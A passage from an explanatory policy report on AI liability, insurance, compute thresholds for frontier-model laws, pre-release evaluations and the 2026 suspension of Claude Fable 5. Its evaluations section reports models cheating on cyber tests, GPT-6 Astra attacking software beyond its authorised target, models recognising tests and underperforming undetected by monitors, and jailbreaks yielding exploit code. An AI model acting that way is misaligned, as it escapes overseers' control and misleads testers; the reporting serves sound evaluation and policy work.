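A similar pool for AI would compensate victims better than it would deter developers. If five developers with $100 billion each agreed to share the cost of any catastrophe, the victims of a $1 trillion loss could collect $500 billion instead of $100 billion. But the developer that caused the loss would still lose only its own $100 billion, so its incentive to take care would be no stronger.

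The other four now have a reason to watch it. American reactor operators do watch one another. After the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and shares lessons from mistakes. They also had a motive besides the shared bill, because another accident anywhere could have turned the public against the whole industry.

The most important difference between Weil's plan and the Price-Anderson Act is that the Act caps what a company can owe, while Weil wants companies to pay for more of the risk than they do now. Nuclear operators also need a licence from a federal regulator that sets detailed safety rules. Liability supplements this regulation and was never meant to keep reactors safe by itself.

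### What insurers will cover

Insurers have become more cautious about AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. An insurer that adopts them can sell a business ordinary liability cover without paying for injuries that a chatbot causes. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader exclusion for claims arising from almost any use of AI.

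Developers have little insurance compared with what they might owe. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of insurance for AI risks, although some of the newspaper's sources put the figure much lower. Even $300 million would cover only 0.03 percent of the loss in the $1 trillion example.

Insurers set prices using past claims and rely on losses not all happening at once. Catastrophic AI risk has no past claims. Harm that grows with adoption produces plenty, but a flaw in one popular model could injure customers of thousands of businesses in the same week. Even if each loss is small, ten thousand unexpected claims could be harder for an insurer to cope with than one very large claim.

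Some specialist firms are trying to sell the cover that larger insurers exclude. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up founded in 2025, audits AI agents against its own safety standard and arranges cover for those that pass. This could improve safety by rewarding customers for precautions, as insurers once did with sprinklers. It suits failures such as leaked data or false answers, which are frequent enough to measure. A start-up could not come close to covering the losses from a catastrophe, and perhaps the whole industry could not either, since American property and casualty insurers together hold only around $1 trillion of capital to cover every kind of risk.

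### New laws on liability

Europe has settled whether software is a product, the dispute holding up the San Francisco cases. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product even when people use it over the internet. Companies are liable for defective products without proof of carelessness, and damages have no upper limit. The directive covers death, physical injury, damage to property and medically recognised psychological harm, so it could apply to a case like the Raines' in Europe.

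It also makes proof easier. A court can order a company to disclose evidence. When technical complexity makes a defect or causal link excessively hard to prove, the court can presume it if the claimant shows that it is likely, and the company must then prove otherwise. A company also cannot reduce its liability merely because someone else's act contributed to the damage, which weakens the defence that an attacker intervened. The victim must still persuade a court that helping with a weapon makes a model defective.

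The directive leaves gaps in covering catastrophic harm. In most member states, a company can escape liability if no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, a defence that may often apply to new capabilities. The directive also excludes free, open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. And it doesn't require developers to carry insurance, so although liability is unlimited, a developer without enough coverage can pay only until it goes bankrupt.

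The EU's revised Product Liability Directive does not cover discrimination, so it does not help a woman whom a hiring tool ranks below equally qualified men. The European Commission had proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have helped people bring such claims by making it easier to link a company's fault to an AI system's output. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Claims based on fault therefore depend on each country's own law.

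US Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products and let injured people sue under federal law. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, would instead protect developers from some suits over errors that occur when doctors, lawyers and other professionals use their systems, if the developers publish enough about how the systems work. California's SB 813, as first drafted, would have given developers a legal defence if private bodies had certified their models. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators have also discussed a duty to design models with the aim of preventing catastrophe. Federal bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

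## Does training compute pick out the dangerous models?

A law that imposes duties before any injury has to define in advance which models it covers, whereas a court deciding a liability case can start from the model involved in the injury. Since 2023, lawmakers have mostly used training compute to define coverage, on the theory that the models that took the most computation to train are the most likely to be dangerous.

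### Why lawmakers chose compute

For a standard language model, the estimate that a developer makes before training is simple. The model needs about six operations for each parameter and each token (a word or part of a word) of training text:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with 1 trillion parameters on 15 trillion tokens of text would take about 9 × 10^25 FLOP. Training it on 17 trillion tokens would take slightly more than 10^26, the threshold that California and New York use. The company would know this months before anyone could test whether the model helps someone make a pathogen.

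That timing was much of the appeal. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, accepts that regulating particular capabilities would be more direct, but points out that people often discover these only after training or even after release. Cost was another attraction. Toner and Fist, summarising workshops on defining frontier AI, noted that the largest training runs cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, so a high threshold automatically exempts small developers.

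Compute had also been a good guide to ability. By Belfield's figures, GPT-4 used about 10,000 times as much training compute as GPT-2, and it was clearly more capable to anyone who tried both. But LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* warned in 2024 that compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. A compute threshold can therefore go wrong at either step.

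In another 2024 paper, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended compute as a first filter for deciding which models deserve a closer look. Sara Hooker argued in a paper the same year that the relationship between compute and risk was too unstable to build policy on. Both papers came out before OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, and o1 made much of what Hooker had warned about a practical problem.

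### What crossing a threshold sets off

The EU uses two training-compute thresholds. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model trained with more than 10^23 FLOP normally counts as general-purpose if it can generate language, or images or video from text. Its provider must keep technical documentation and publish a summary of the training content. Above 10^25 FLOP, the AI Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk, and the provider must also notify the Commission, test the model, and assess and reduce the risks. The Commission can also designate a model below the second threshold as posing systemic risk (European Commission, 2025).

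These duties have applied since August 2025. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reported that the Commission could start imposing fines in August 2026. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its training compute threshold at 10^26 FLOP. Under the text archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a company becomes a "frontier developer" as soon as it starts training a model that it intends to take past the threshold. It must then publish a short report with each new frontier model, giving basic facts such as the intended uses, and tell the state about serious safety incidents.

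The law places heavier duties on "large frontier developers", those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. They must publish and follow a framework for assessing catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. They must also publish summaries of their assessments and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. No company needs permission to train or release a model.

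Because of the revenue test, a start-up with billions of dollars in investment but few sales could train a model well past 10^26 FLOP without having to publish a safety framework. A model's ability to help someone build a weapon does not depend on its developer's sales, though revenue is a reasonable guide to how much paperwork the developer can afford.

New York's RAISE Act uses the same two tests and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2026). The legislature passed an earlier version in 2025 that would also have covered some smaller models trained on a frontier model's outputs. It later repealed that version and replaced it with one that omits this clause.

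New York does add a registration duty. To develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, a large frontier developer must file a statement of who owns it and whom to contact, according to the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026). The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, which over a year is less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company the duty covers, though other penalties may apply. The state has opened its filing portal, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. Illinois has also enacted a law on frontier models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

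Few governments elsewhere use a numerical threshold. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined rules in twenty jurisdictions, including the EU but not the United States or China. Seventeen had some definition of general-purpose AI. Fifteen of those relied on a written description, the type of content a model produces, or both. Only the EU and South Korea added what the paper calls a "capability-based" trigger. Despite its name, this category covers numerical thresholds such as training compute or parameter count, which measure a model's size rather than what it can do.

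High compute thresholds may be rare partly because they would cover no domestic developers. By the mapping's criterion, none of the twenty jurisdictions hosts a developer that has trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. Outside estimates put France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere below that level.

### How well compute predicts capability now

The research institute Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP and that training xAI's Grok 4, from 2025, took about 5 × 10^26. By that estimate, GPT-4's training compute was twice the EU's threshold but only a fifth of California's. GPT-4 is long obsolete, yet the EU would still presume that a new model trained with the same amount of compute poses systemic risk.

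Epoch also concluded that GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released a few months earlier. A compute threshold set between the two would have covered GPT-4.5 but not GPT-5, even though GPT-5 was more capable.

There are no comparable estimates for the leading closed models of 2026 because their developers do not publish the figures. Someone with access to a company's records can easily verify compute, but everyone else has to trust the company's account of which models exceed the threshold.

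The GPT-5 result is mainly due to a change in how companies train models. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text. In reinforcement learning, it attempts problems, and the developer's software strengthens whatever approach earned a reward. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) write in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that pretraining was once thought to take about 99% of the compute. By 2025, observers estimated that later training took 10% to 20% and expected that share to grow.

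California and New York both count reinforcement learning towards the 10^26-operation threshold, so a developer cannot avoid it simply by moving compute from pretraining to later training. But an operation used for reinforcement learning may improve some abilities much more than one used for pretraining. OpenAI's small o3-mini matched the full-sized o1 in mathematics and coding only months after o1 appeared, and Ball and Ramakrishnan think it unlikely that OpenAI's mini models crossed 10^26 FLOP.

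People can disagree even about how to count training compute. Developers now train models partly on text that other models wrote. The AI Act's preamble includes the compute used to generate such data, while California's definition does not mention it. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should also count a failed experiment, or repeat the count when a run crashes and restarts from a saved copy. Lawmakers can answer these questions, but two states could answer them differently and reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

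Inference compute, the compute a model uses when it runs, weakens the link further. Models like o1 reason through a problem before answering, and they do better on many tasks when they reason for longer. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a capability requires 10^26 FLOP of training if the model answers at once, but only 10^24 if it makes many attempts or reasons at length. None of the thresholds described above counts inference compute.

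A model's danger also depends partly on the user's budget. The same downloaded model might be useless to a person with a laptop but useful to a group that can rent a thousand chips for a week. Any figure recorded at the end of training would be the same in both cases.

Distillation gives developers another way to get more capability from less compute. A company trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a large "teacher", and the student acquires some of the teacher's skill with a fraction of the compute. On a natural reading of California's law, the teacher's training compute does not count towards the student's total, because the student is a new model rather than a modified version of the teacher. A rival that distils a model through paid access may not know how much compute was used to train the teacher.

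Changing an existing model can take even less compute. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that, in the EU, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model normally takes on a provider's duties only if the change uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model the size of Grok 4, a third is about 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP, or roughly eight times the compute used to train GPT-4. Removing the safeguards from an open-weight model takes a tiny fraction of that. The one-third rule spares thousands of businesses that adapt models for ordinary purposes, but it would rarely apply to someone who made a model more dangerous.

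### How a fixed threshold ages

Developers also keep finding more efficient ways to train. Suppose a dangerous capability first appears in a model that took C FLOP, and that better algorithms cut the compute needed by a factor of g each year. After t years the same capability needs C ÷ g^t. It drops below a threshold T after:

t = log(C ÷ T) ÷ log(g)

Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months, or falling by close to 3x a year. Their range was a little under 2x to a little over 5x a year. The table uses 3x, with a faster pace of 6x in brackets.

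| Compute the capability first needed | Years until it needs less than 10^26 FLOP | Years until it needs less than 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 0 | 2.1 (1.3) |
| 5 × 10^26 | 1.5 (0.9) | 3.6 (2.2) |
| 10^27 | 2.1 (1.3) | 4.2 (2.6) |

If a model trained with as much compute as Grok 4 were the first that could guide a novice through making a pathogen, a developer could build an equally dangerous model below California's compute threshold within a year and a half, and below the EU's in two to four years.

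The estimate is based on how well models predict ordinary text. The compute needed for a particular dangerous skill could fall faster or more slowly, so the speed of the decline is much less certain than its direction. Skills that depend on much obscure knowledge may be hard to fit into a small model. Reinforcement learning could speed up the decline for skills such as hacking, where software can check whether an attempt worked.

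As the compute needed for a capability falls, so does the cost of training a model that has it. According to LawAI, a training run above 10^26 FLOP cost more than $100 million in 2024. Needing a tenth of the compute would cut that to about $10 million, even if chip prices didn't fall. Many more organisations can afford $10 million than $100 million, so k, the number of actors with access to the capability, can rise just as the law stops applying to new models that have it.

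A fixed compute threshold is useful mainly when a dangerous capability first appears. The first models with the capability usually come from companies at the frontier, so the law covers them. Later models can reach the same capability with less compute and fall below the threshold, while more and more models that pose no unusual danger exceed it. Belfield thought a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would be possible by 2030. If companies approach that scale, runs of 10^26 FLOP will be routine.

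Updating the threshold does not fully solve this, because the two problems call for opposite changes. Lawmakers would have to raise it as training runs grow if they wanted to keep covering only the leading models. But they would have to cut it by a factor of three every year to keep covering a fixed capability, which would take it from 10^26 to about 10^24 in a little over four years. By then it would cover a huge number of harmless models. Toner and Fist had drawn this distinction between models at the cutting edge and models above a set level of risk, and they considered the cutting edge the more feasible target.

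The May 2024 version of SB 1047, a California bill that the governor later vetoed, covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. It also covered any model that developers could reasonably expect to perform as well as a 10^26 FLOP model from 2024, even if it used less compute. After objections that the bill would stifle innovation, legislators replaced this second clause with a condition that a model was covered only if its training cost more than $100 million. LawAI points out that the change swapped a safeguard against covering too few models for one against covering too many.

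SB 53 contains neither clause. Its opening findings state that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the definitions, but only the legislature can change them.

Training compute thresholds do not help with risk that grows with adoption. A developer uses the training compute before releasing the model, so the figure is the same whether the model ends up with a thousand users or a billion. A small, cheap model inside a popular messaging app could give bad medical advice to hundreds of millions of people without coming near any of these thresholds for frontier or systemic risk.

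### Other triggers

Ball and Ramakrishnan would base regulation on the company rather than the model. In their example, the law would cover any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development for advanced general-purpose AI. Legislators would not have to decide what counts as training compute or when an updated model becomes a new one. A covered company would also be responsible for dangers that no single model creates, such as failing to protect a valuable algorithm from spies or running hundreds of small models together as one powerful system.

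A company might try to avoid regulation by splitting its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and banking regulators have long been able to treat firms under common control as one, and that evasion would be obvious in an industry with so few leading companies. California's revenue test already adds affiliates together. Ball and Ramakrishnan also describe an intermediate design, in which training one model above 10^26 FLOP would subject a company's wider activities to regulation. SB 53, which California enacted less than three months after their paper, is fairly close to this design.

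Ball and Ramakrishnan are more troubled by another objection, that a law aimed at the biggest spenders will miss dangerous capabilities if they spread to models well behind the frontier. They admit that they have no very good answer, and suggest massive investment in making critical infrastructure more resilient. A spending threshold is easier to administer than a compute threshold, and it suits the first appearance of a dangerous capability, including inside the company. But it becomes less effective as the capability gets cheaper to develop, much as a compute threshold does.

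Counting users would suit risks that grow with use much better than measuring training compute. The EU already does this for online platforms, which face extra duties once they have 45 million monthly users in the Union. The number of users is also one of the criteria the Commission considers under the AI Act when it designates a model as posing systemic risk. But a user count would miss a dangerous model that only its developer's staff or a handful of attackers were using.

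Inference compute is harder to classify because it could measure either use or capability. The total compute a company uses to run a model is a rough guide to how much people use it. The compute used on a single task is a better guide to how capable the model can be on that task. A law could use either figure, but the two would pick out different models.

Ansari examined twenty ways of monitoring or controlling AI at the point of use and judged that fifteen rely on technology already in commercial use. These ratings assume a large, cooperative provider. None of the twenty was adequate against a state running its own models, and those that rely on a provider are less effective for open-weight models. Inspecting individual requests would also intrude on users' privacy far more than counting the operations in a training run.

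Lawmakers could instead use a test for the dangerous capability itself. Such a trigger would not weaken as algorithms improve, since a $10 million model found to have the capability would face the same duties as a $1 billion one. But someone has to run the test, and Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that companies would have a reason not to if a bad result brought them under the law. A model's abilities are also hardest to measure during training, when some of the dangers may already be present.

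In practice, laws use training compute to determine which developers must test their models, and the test results determine which precautions follow. A large developer in California has to define its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities and explain what it will do when a model reaches them. The European Commission can also designate a capable model for stricter duties even if it took little compute to train, either on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. Of the European, Californian and New York rules, only this power could bring a new low-compute model under the stricter duties for a dangerous capability that earlier models already had, and someone must first notice what the model can do.

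## What can tests before release find, and what do they miss?

Developers and governments run dangerous-capability evaluations, ideally before release, to find out whether a model could help someone make a weapon or break into a power company.

### How an evaluation is built

Testers begin with a threat pathway, the steps a particular kind of person would have to complete to cause a particular harm. The choice of person matters a great deal because a model's usefulness depends on what that person already has. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares an attacker's resources to a partly built ladder. A state laboratory already has staff, equipment and materials, so a model that fills one gap in its knowledge might be enough to complete the pathway. A novice may have many other gaps that no model can fill.

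Next, the testers identify the steps where people usually get stuck and write tasks that represent them. Volunteers can't be asked to grow a dangerous pathogen, so they might plan a procedure on paper or carry out a harmless one instead. Hacking is easier to test realistically, because a simulated company network can run the same software as a real one.

The testers then try to get the best performance they can out of the model, a process called elicitation. A determined attacker would give the model good tools and many attempts, so the testers should too. They often switch off the safeguards that make the public version refuse, because a refusal would hide what the model can do.

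The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has measured how much this effort affects test results. It gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 six hacking tasks that it estimated would each take a human expert at least eight hours. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. When AISI removed the limit, the model also solved the sixth on every attempt.

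Finally, the testers compare the results with what people can do without the model, since a model that only repeats what anyone can find online adds little risk. In one study that CSIS cites, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan for laboratory work on a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. If 10% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, those odds would mean that about 34% of the group with AI did, which is 3.4 times as many, not 4.7. The study measured only the writing of a plan, and a trial in a real laboratory with mid-2025 models found no significant effect.

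### What a success or a failure proves

If a model completes a dangerous task even once, the capability exists. If it fails, the testers have learned much less.

If a model succeeds at a task in 10% of attempts, it will fail ten times in a row about 35% of the time (0.9^10 = 0.35), and testers might then report that it can't do the task. An attacker who made 50 attempts would have a 99.5% chance of succeeding at least once.

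A model may also fail a test for reasons that have little to do with the skill being tested. In April 2026, AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on the kind of computers that control industrial equipment. The model got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network and never finished. AISI therefore cautioned in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that the result did not necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking industrial systems. In May, AISI reported that a newer version of the model had completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts.

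Testers also have to check a model's successes by reading through what it did. AISI has found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, and a model that gets the answer through a flaw in the test has not necessarily shown the skill the testers wanted to measure.

### Attacks on simulated networks

The Last Ones, AISI's simulation of an attack on a company network, has 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimates the attack would take a person 20 hours. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. A newer version of the model, which AISI tested in May, finished the attack in 6 of 10 attempts.

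With so few attempts, the rise from three to six could be luck. If the two versions were equally good, a gap that large in favour of the newer one would appear more than one time in ten. The newer version's success on Cooling Tower makes a real improvement more likely. If the improvement is real, a test of one version does not show what the next can do, even if the developer sells both under the same name.

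Both simulations are easier than an attack on a well-run company. The model started with access to the network, no one was defending it, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems on its own.

AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, a network with stronger security and no planted way in. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December, AISI announced that GPT-6.2 Astra had broken in on all 12 attempts. The older GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it finished, while the even older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

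*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes important limits to this result. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, and the network had automated protection but no security team to respond to an attack. A configuration error also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. But it thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones, according to *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* (Infosecurity Magazine).

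GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took about 15 hours and cost $168. Few attackers would lack the money for that, so the number who could use the capability (k in the earlier formula) would depend mostly on how many could get such a model without its safeguards.

### What a model does without being asked

In all of these tests, AISI told the model to attack. AISI also tests whether models attack targets that no one asked them to attack. This matters because an AI system acting on its own could be one of the k actors.

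In tests published in September, AISI gave models very difficult simulated cybersecurity exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other AI models simulated the outside world, so nothing real was at risk. With its cyber safeguards switched off, GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on software outside the exercise in 29.2% of runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none.

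The wording of the instructions made a large difference. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports an earlier AISI count in which Astra behaved this way in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Astra often asked for permission before acting, but sometimes went ahead after receiving only an automated reply.

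OpenAI's own test had ranked the two newer models in the opposite order. OpenAI reported that, when given a difficult or impossible task, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in 0%. The results of the two tests could both be correct, because the tasks were different. A model's tendencies seem to depend heavily on the situation, so good behaviour in one simulation is weak evidence of how it will behave in another.

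### Who runs the tests

Developers do much of the testing themselves. The main government tester in the United States is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Department of Commerce. It has access to OpenAI's models under a voluntary agreement, as OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) explains. By September 2025, CAISI had been evaluating the company's models for more than a year, including for cyber, chemical and biological capabilities. OpenAI has a similar agreement with the UK's AISI.

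CAISI's tests of ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user, also show why testers' skill and persistence matter. These tests examined the product's security rather than a dangerous capability. CAISI found two security flaws but at first wrongly thought that attackers could not exploit them. It later combined the flaws with a way of misleading the AI model itself, and the resulting attack worked about half the time.

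Private firms also test models. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges in one of the company's test suites, up from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo Research, which looks for deception and sabotage, had three days to test a near-final version of Astra.

Before release, an outside tester can examine a closed model only if the developer agrees, and the developer decides which version to share and for how long. After a problem emerged with GPT-5.5's safeguards, OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its external testing campaigns had confirmed the fix. But AISI could not properly check the final version. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* objected that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release.

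A developer that chooses its testers could also favour lenient ones. AISI's September findings show that a tester with voluntary access can still publish unwelcome results. But AISI is a government body, and a private firm hoping for more work from the same developer would find it harder to publish such results. Anyone can test an open-weight model without permission, but only after its release.

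### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested. In September 2025, Apollo and OpenAI described an experimental OpenAI training run in which the model's rate of showing this awareness rose from 2% to 20.6%.

The rates for GPT-6 Astra are higher, although they come from different tests. OpenAI reports that in Apollo's tests, Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples at one high-effort setting and 50.6% at the maximum. GPT-5.5's rate was 27.7% at the first setting. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra in either direction, because test awareness was so common and Apollo had so little time to test. Even these awareness rates could be too low, because a model might recognise a test without writing that down.

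A model that recognises a capability test could also fail it on purpose. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform, the model could do so without being caught by monitors built to detect this. The result gives testers another reason to doubt that a model that fails a test lacks the capability, although it does not show that Astra underperforms without instruction.

Awareness can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. In AISI's September tests, Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, and it may have attacked partly because it thought no one would be hurt. That would make the 29.2% figure a poor guide to its real-world behaviour. But AISI points out that in earlier security incidents, models from other companies wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before exceeding their permitted limits. Even a model that attacks only what it believes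 is simulated is therefore dangerous if it can't reliably recognise a real environment.

### Tests that models outgrow

To show that its model is too weak to be dangerous, a developer needs tests that the model fails. Painter (2025), in *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security*, calls this kind of case an inability argument. The developer should give the model harder and harder tasks until it starts to fail, and justify treating those tasks as stand-ins for the real threat. Painter worried that developers often published test results without showing that they had found the model's limit.

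He also warned that it was becoming difficult to write hard enough tasks. METR, the non-profit where he directs policy, had designed AI research tasks to take an expert eight hours. Models already did about as well as the experts had in their first two hours.

AISI has since had the same problem with its hacking tests. Only six tasks in its main set would take an expert an estimated eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12. The newer Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with the token limit. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber task that models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and the models it tested next exceeded that trend. Zero Energy took five months to build, so AISI needs about as long to prepare a harder test as models need to double the length of task they can complete.

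More realistic tests can also be more dangerous to run. In one of AISI's cyber exercises, AI agents acted against real people and organisations.

Painter expected developers to move from arguing that their models are incapable of serious harm to arguing that safeguards and monitoring will prevent it. Testers would then have to examine the safeguards on the version the public will use, which AISI could not properly do with GPT-5.5.

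### Why a clean record misses harm that grows with use

A chatbot can give bad medical advice without having a dangerous capability, so testers mainly need to know how often it does. The number of test runs limits how low a failure rate they can rule out.

If a model fails with probability p in each conversation, and the conversations are independent, the chance that n of them all go well is (1 − p)^n. For a failure rate of 0.1% and 3,000 conversations:

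0.999^3,000 ≈ 0.05

A model that fails on average once in every thousand conversations has about a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 without a failure. Statisticians generalise this as the rule of three: after n conversations without a failure, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3 ÷ n. A model that gets through 3,000 test conversations without failing could therefore still have a failure rate of up to 0.1%.

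ChatGPT has about 1.2 billion weekly users. If each of them had one conversation a week of the kind tested, the number of failures could be as high as:

0.001 × 1.2 billion = 1.2 million a week

The true number might be far lower, or even zero, but the test can't show that. Lowering the limit to 1,200 cases a week would take 3 million clean runs. Software can generate and grade that many conversations, but the grader would have to be reliable enough to catch a failure that happens once in a million conversations.

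The test conversations would also have to resemble real ones. OpenAI has tried to achieve this by taking 54,218 coding tasks that its own staff had given to earlier models and having GPT-6 Astra produce a new final response to each. OpenAI's monitoring system flagged 34 responses for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. This comparison is useful, and a developer can make it before release.

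Neither model produced a response in OpenAI's most severe category, misbehaviour that forms part of a broader plan. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 18,000, assuming the monitor would have caught every case. The tasks also came from people who work at an AI company, not from teenagers or patients.

Levy and Perl propose that a public authority set an acceptable failure rate, which would give developers a definite standard to meet. Testers could calculate whether a system's rate is below it. This approach suits risks that grow with use better than it suits weapons risks, because it measures random errors in ordinary operation and does not cover deliberate attacks. Levy and Perl also cite research in which trivial changes to a prompt's format switched models between refusing and complying with harmful requests 5% to 20% of the time, so a low failure rate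 on one set of prompts may not hold when the same requests are formatted slightly differently.

Some harm appears only over many conversations. Sewell Setzer had been talking to Character.AI's chatbots for months before he died, and a tester who graded each reply separately could have missed a growing dependence on them. Testers can simulate long relationships, but they can't know before release how millions of people will rely on a product.

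## What happens when a government can block a model?

A developer that gets a worrying test result can usually release the model anyway, unless a government has the power to stop it.

Under a licensing system, an activity is illegal until an authority permits it. The law sets a standard, applicants have to show that they meet it, and the authority can later withdraw the licence. Companies need this kind of permission to sell a new drug or run a nuclear reactor. If the drug regulator does nothing, the drug stays off the market.

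Registration, as under New York's RAISE Act, asks for much less, because a registered developer does not need the state's approval for its models.

If a government can only suspend models, developers can release them legally unless it acts, whereas licensing requires approval before release. This difference matters most when the evidence about a model is unclear. For example, a model that fails a dangerous task in testing may still be capable of it. A licensing authority could make the developer resolve that doubt before release. A government that could only suspend the model would have to find grounds for doing so, and people could use the model in the meantime.

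### The 2023 case for licensing

In May 2023, Sam Altman told a US Senate committee that a new agency should license the most capable AI models. That July, Markus Anderljung and more than twenty co-authors, some from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, made a fuller argument in *Frontier AI Regulation*. They gave three reasons why ordinary regulation might come too late. Dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, even after release. Developers do not know how to stop people misusing a model once it is available. And capabilities spread quickly, through theft, imitation or the release of a model's weights.

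The paper proposed safety standards, along with registration and reporting so that regulators could see what companies were building. Licensing was one way to enforce the standards. Anderljung and his co-authors reserved it for models that posed a severe threat to public safety. They did not want to impose it on the models of 2023, because they thought the burden might be out of proportion to the risk.

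### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, the United States blocked an AI model even though it had no licensing law for AI models. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Developers could offer the government access for up to 30 days before they released a model to trusted partners (Sobhan, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, 2026).

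On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted organisations, which could use it to find and fix weaknesses in software. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to Anthropic later said the company had told the government about the release several times and the government had not objected.

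Two days after the release, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials about a report by its researchers. The researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets round its safeguards. Fable 5 had identified several software vulnerabilities for them and written code showing how to exploit one. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning.

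On Friday 12 June, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. According to an Anthropic source, the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both versions down, citing a national security threat that it did not describe. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received an export-control directive from the Commerce Department that prohibited access by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Trump had signed off on the decision, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*.

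Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Fable 5 was offline worldwide by about 10 p.m.

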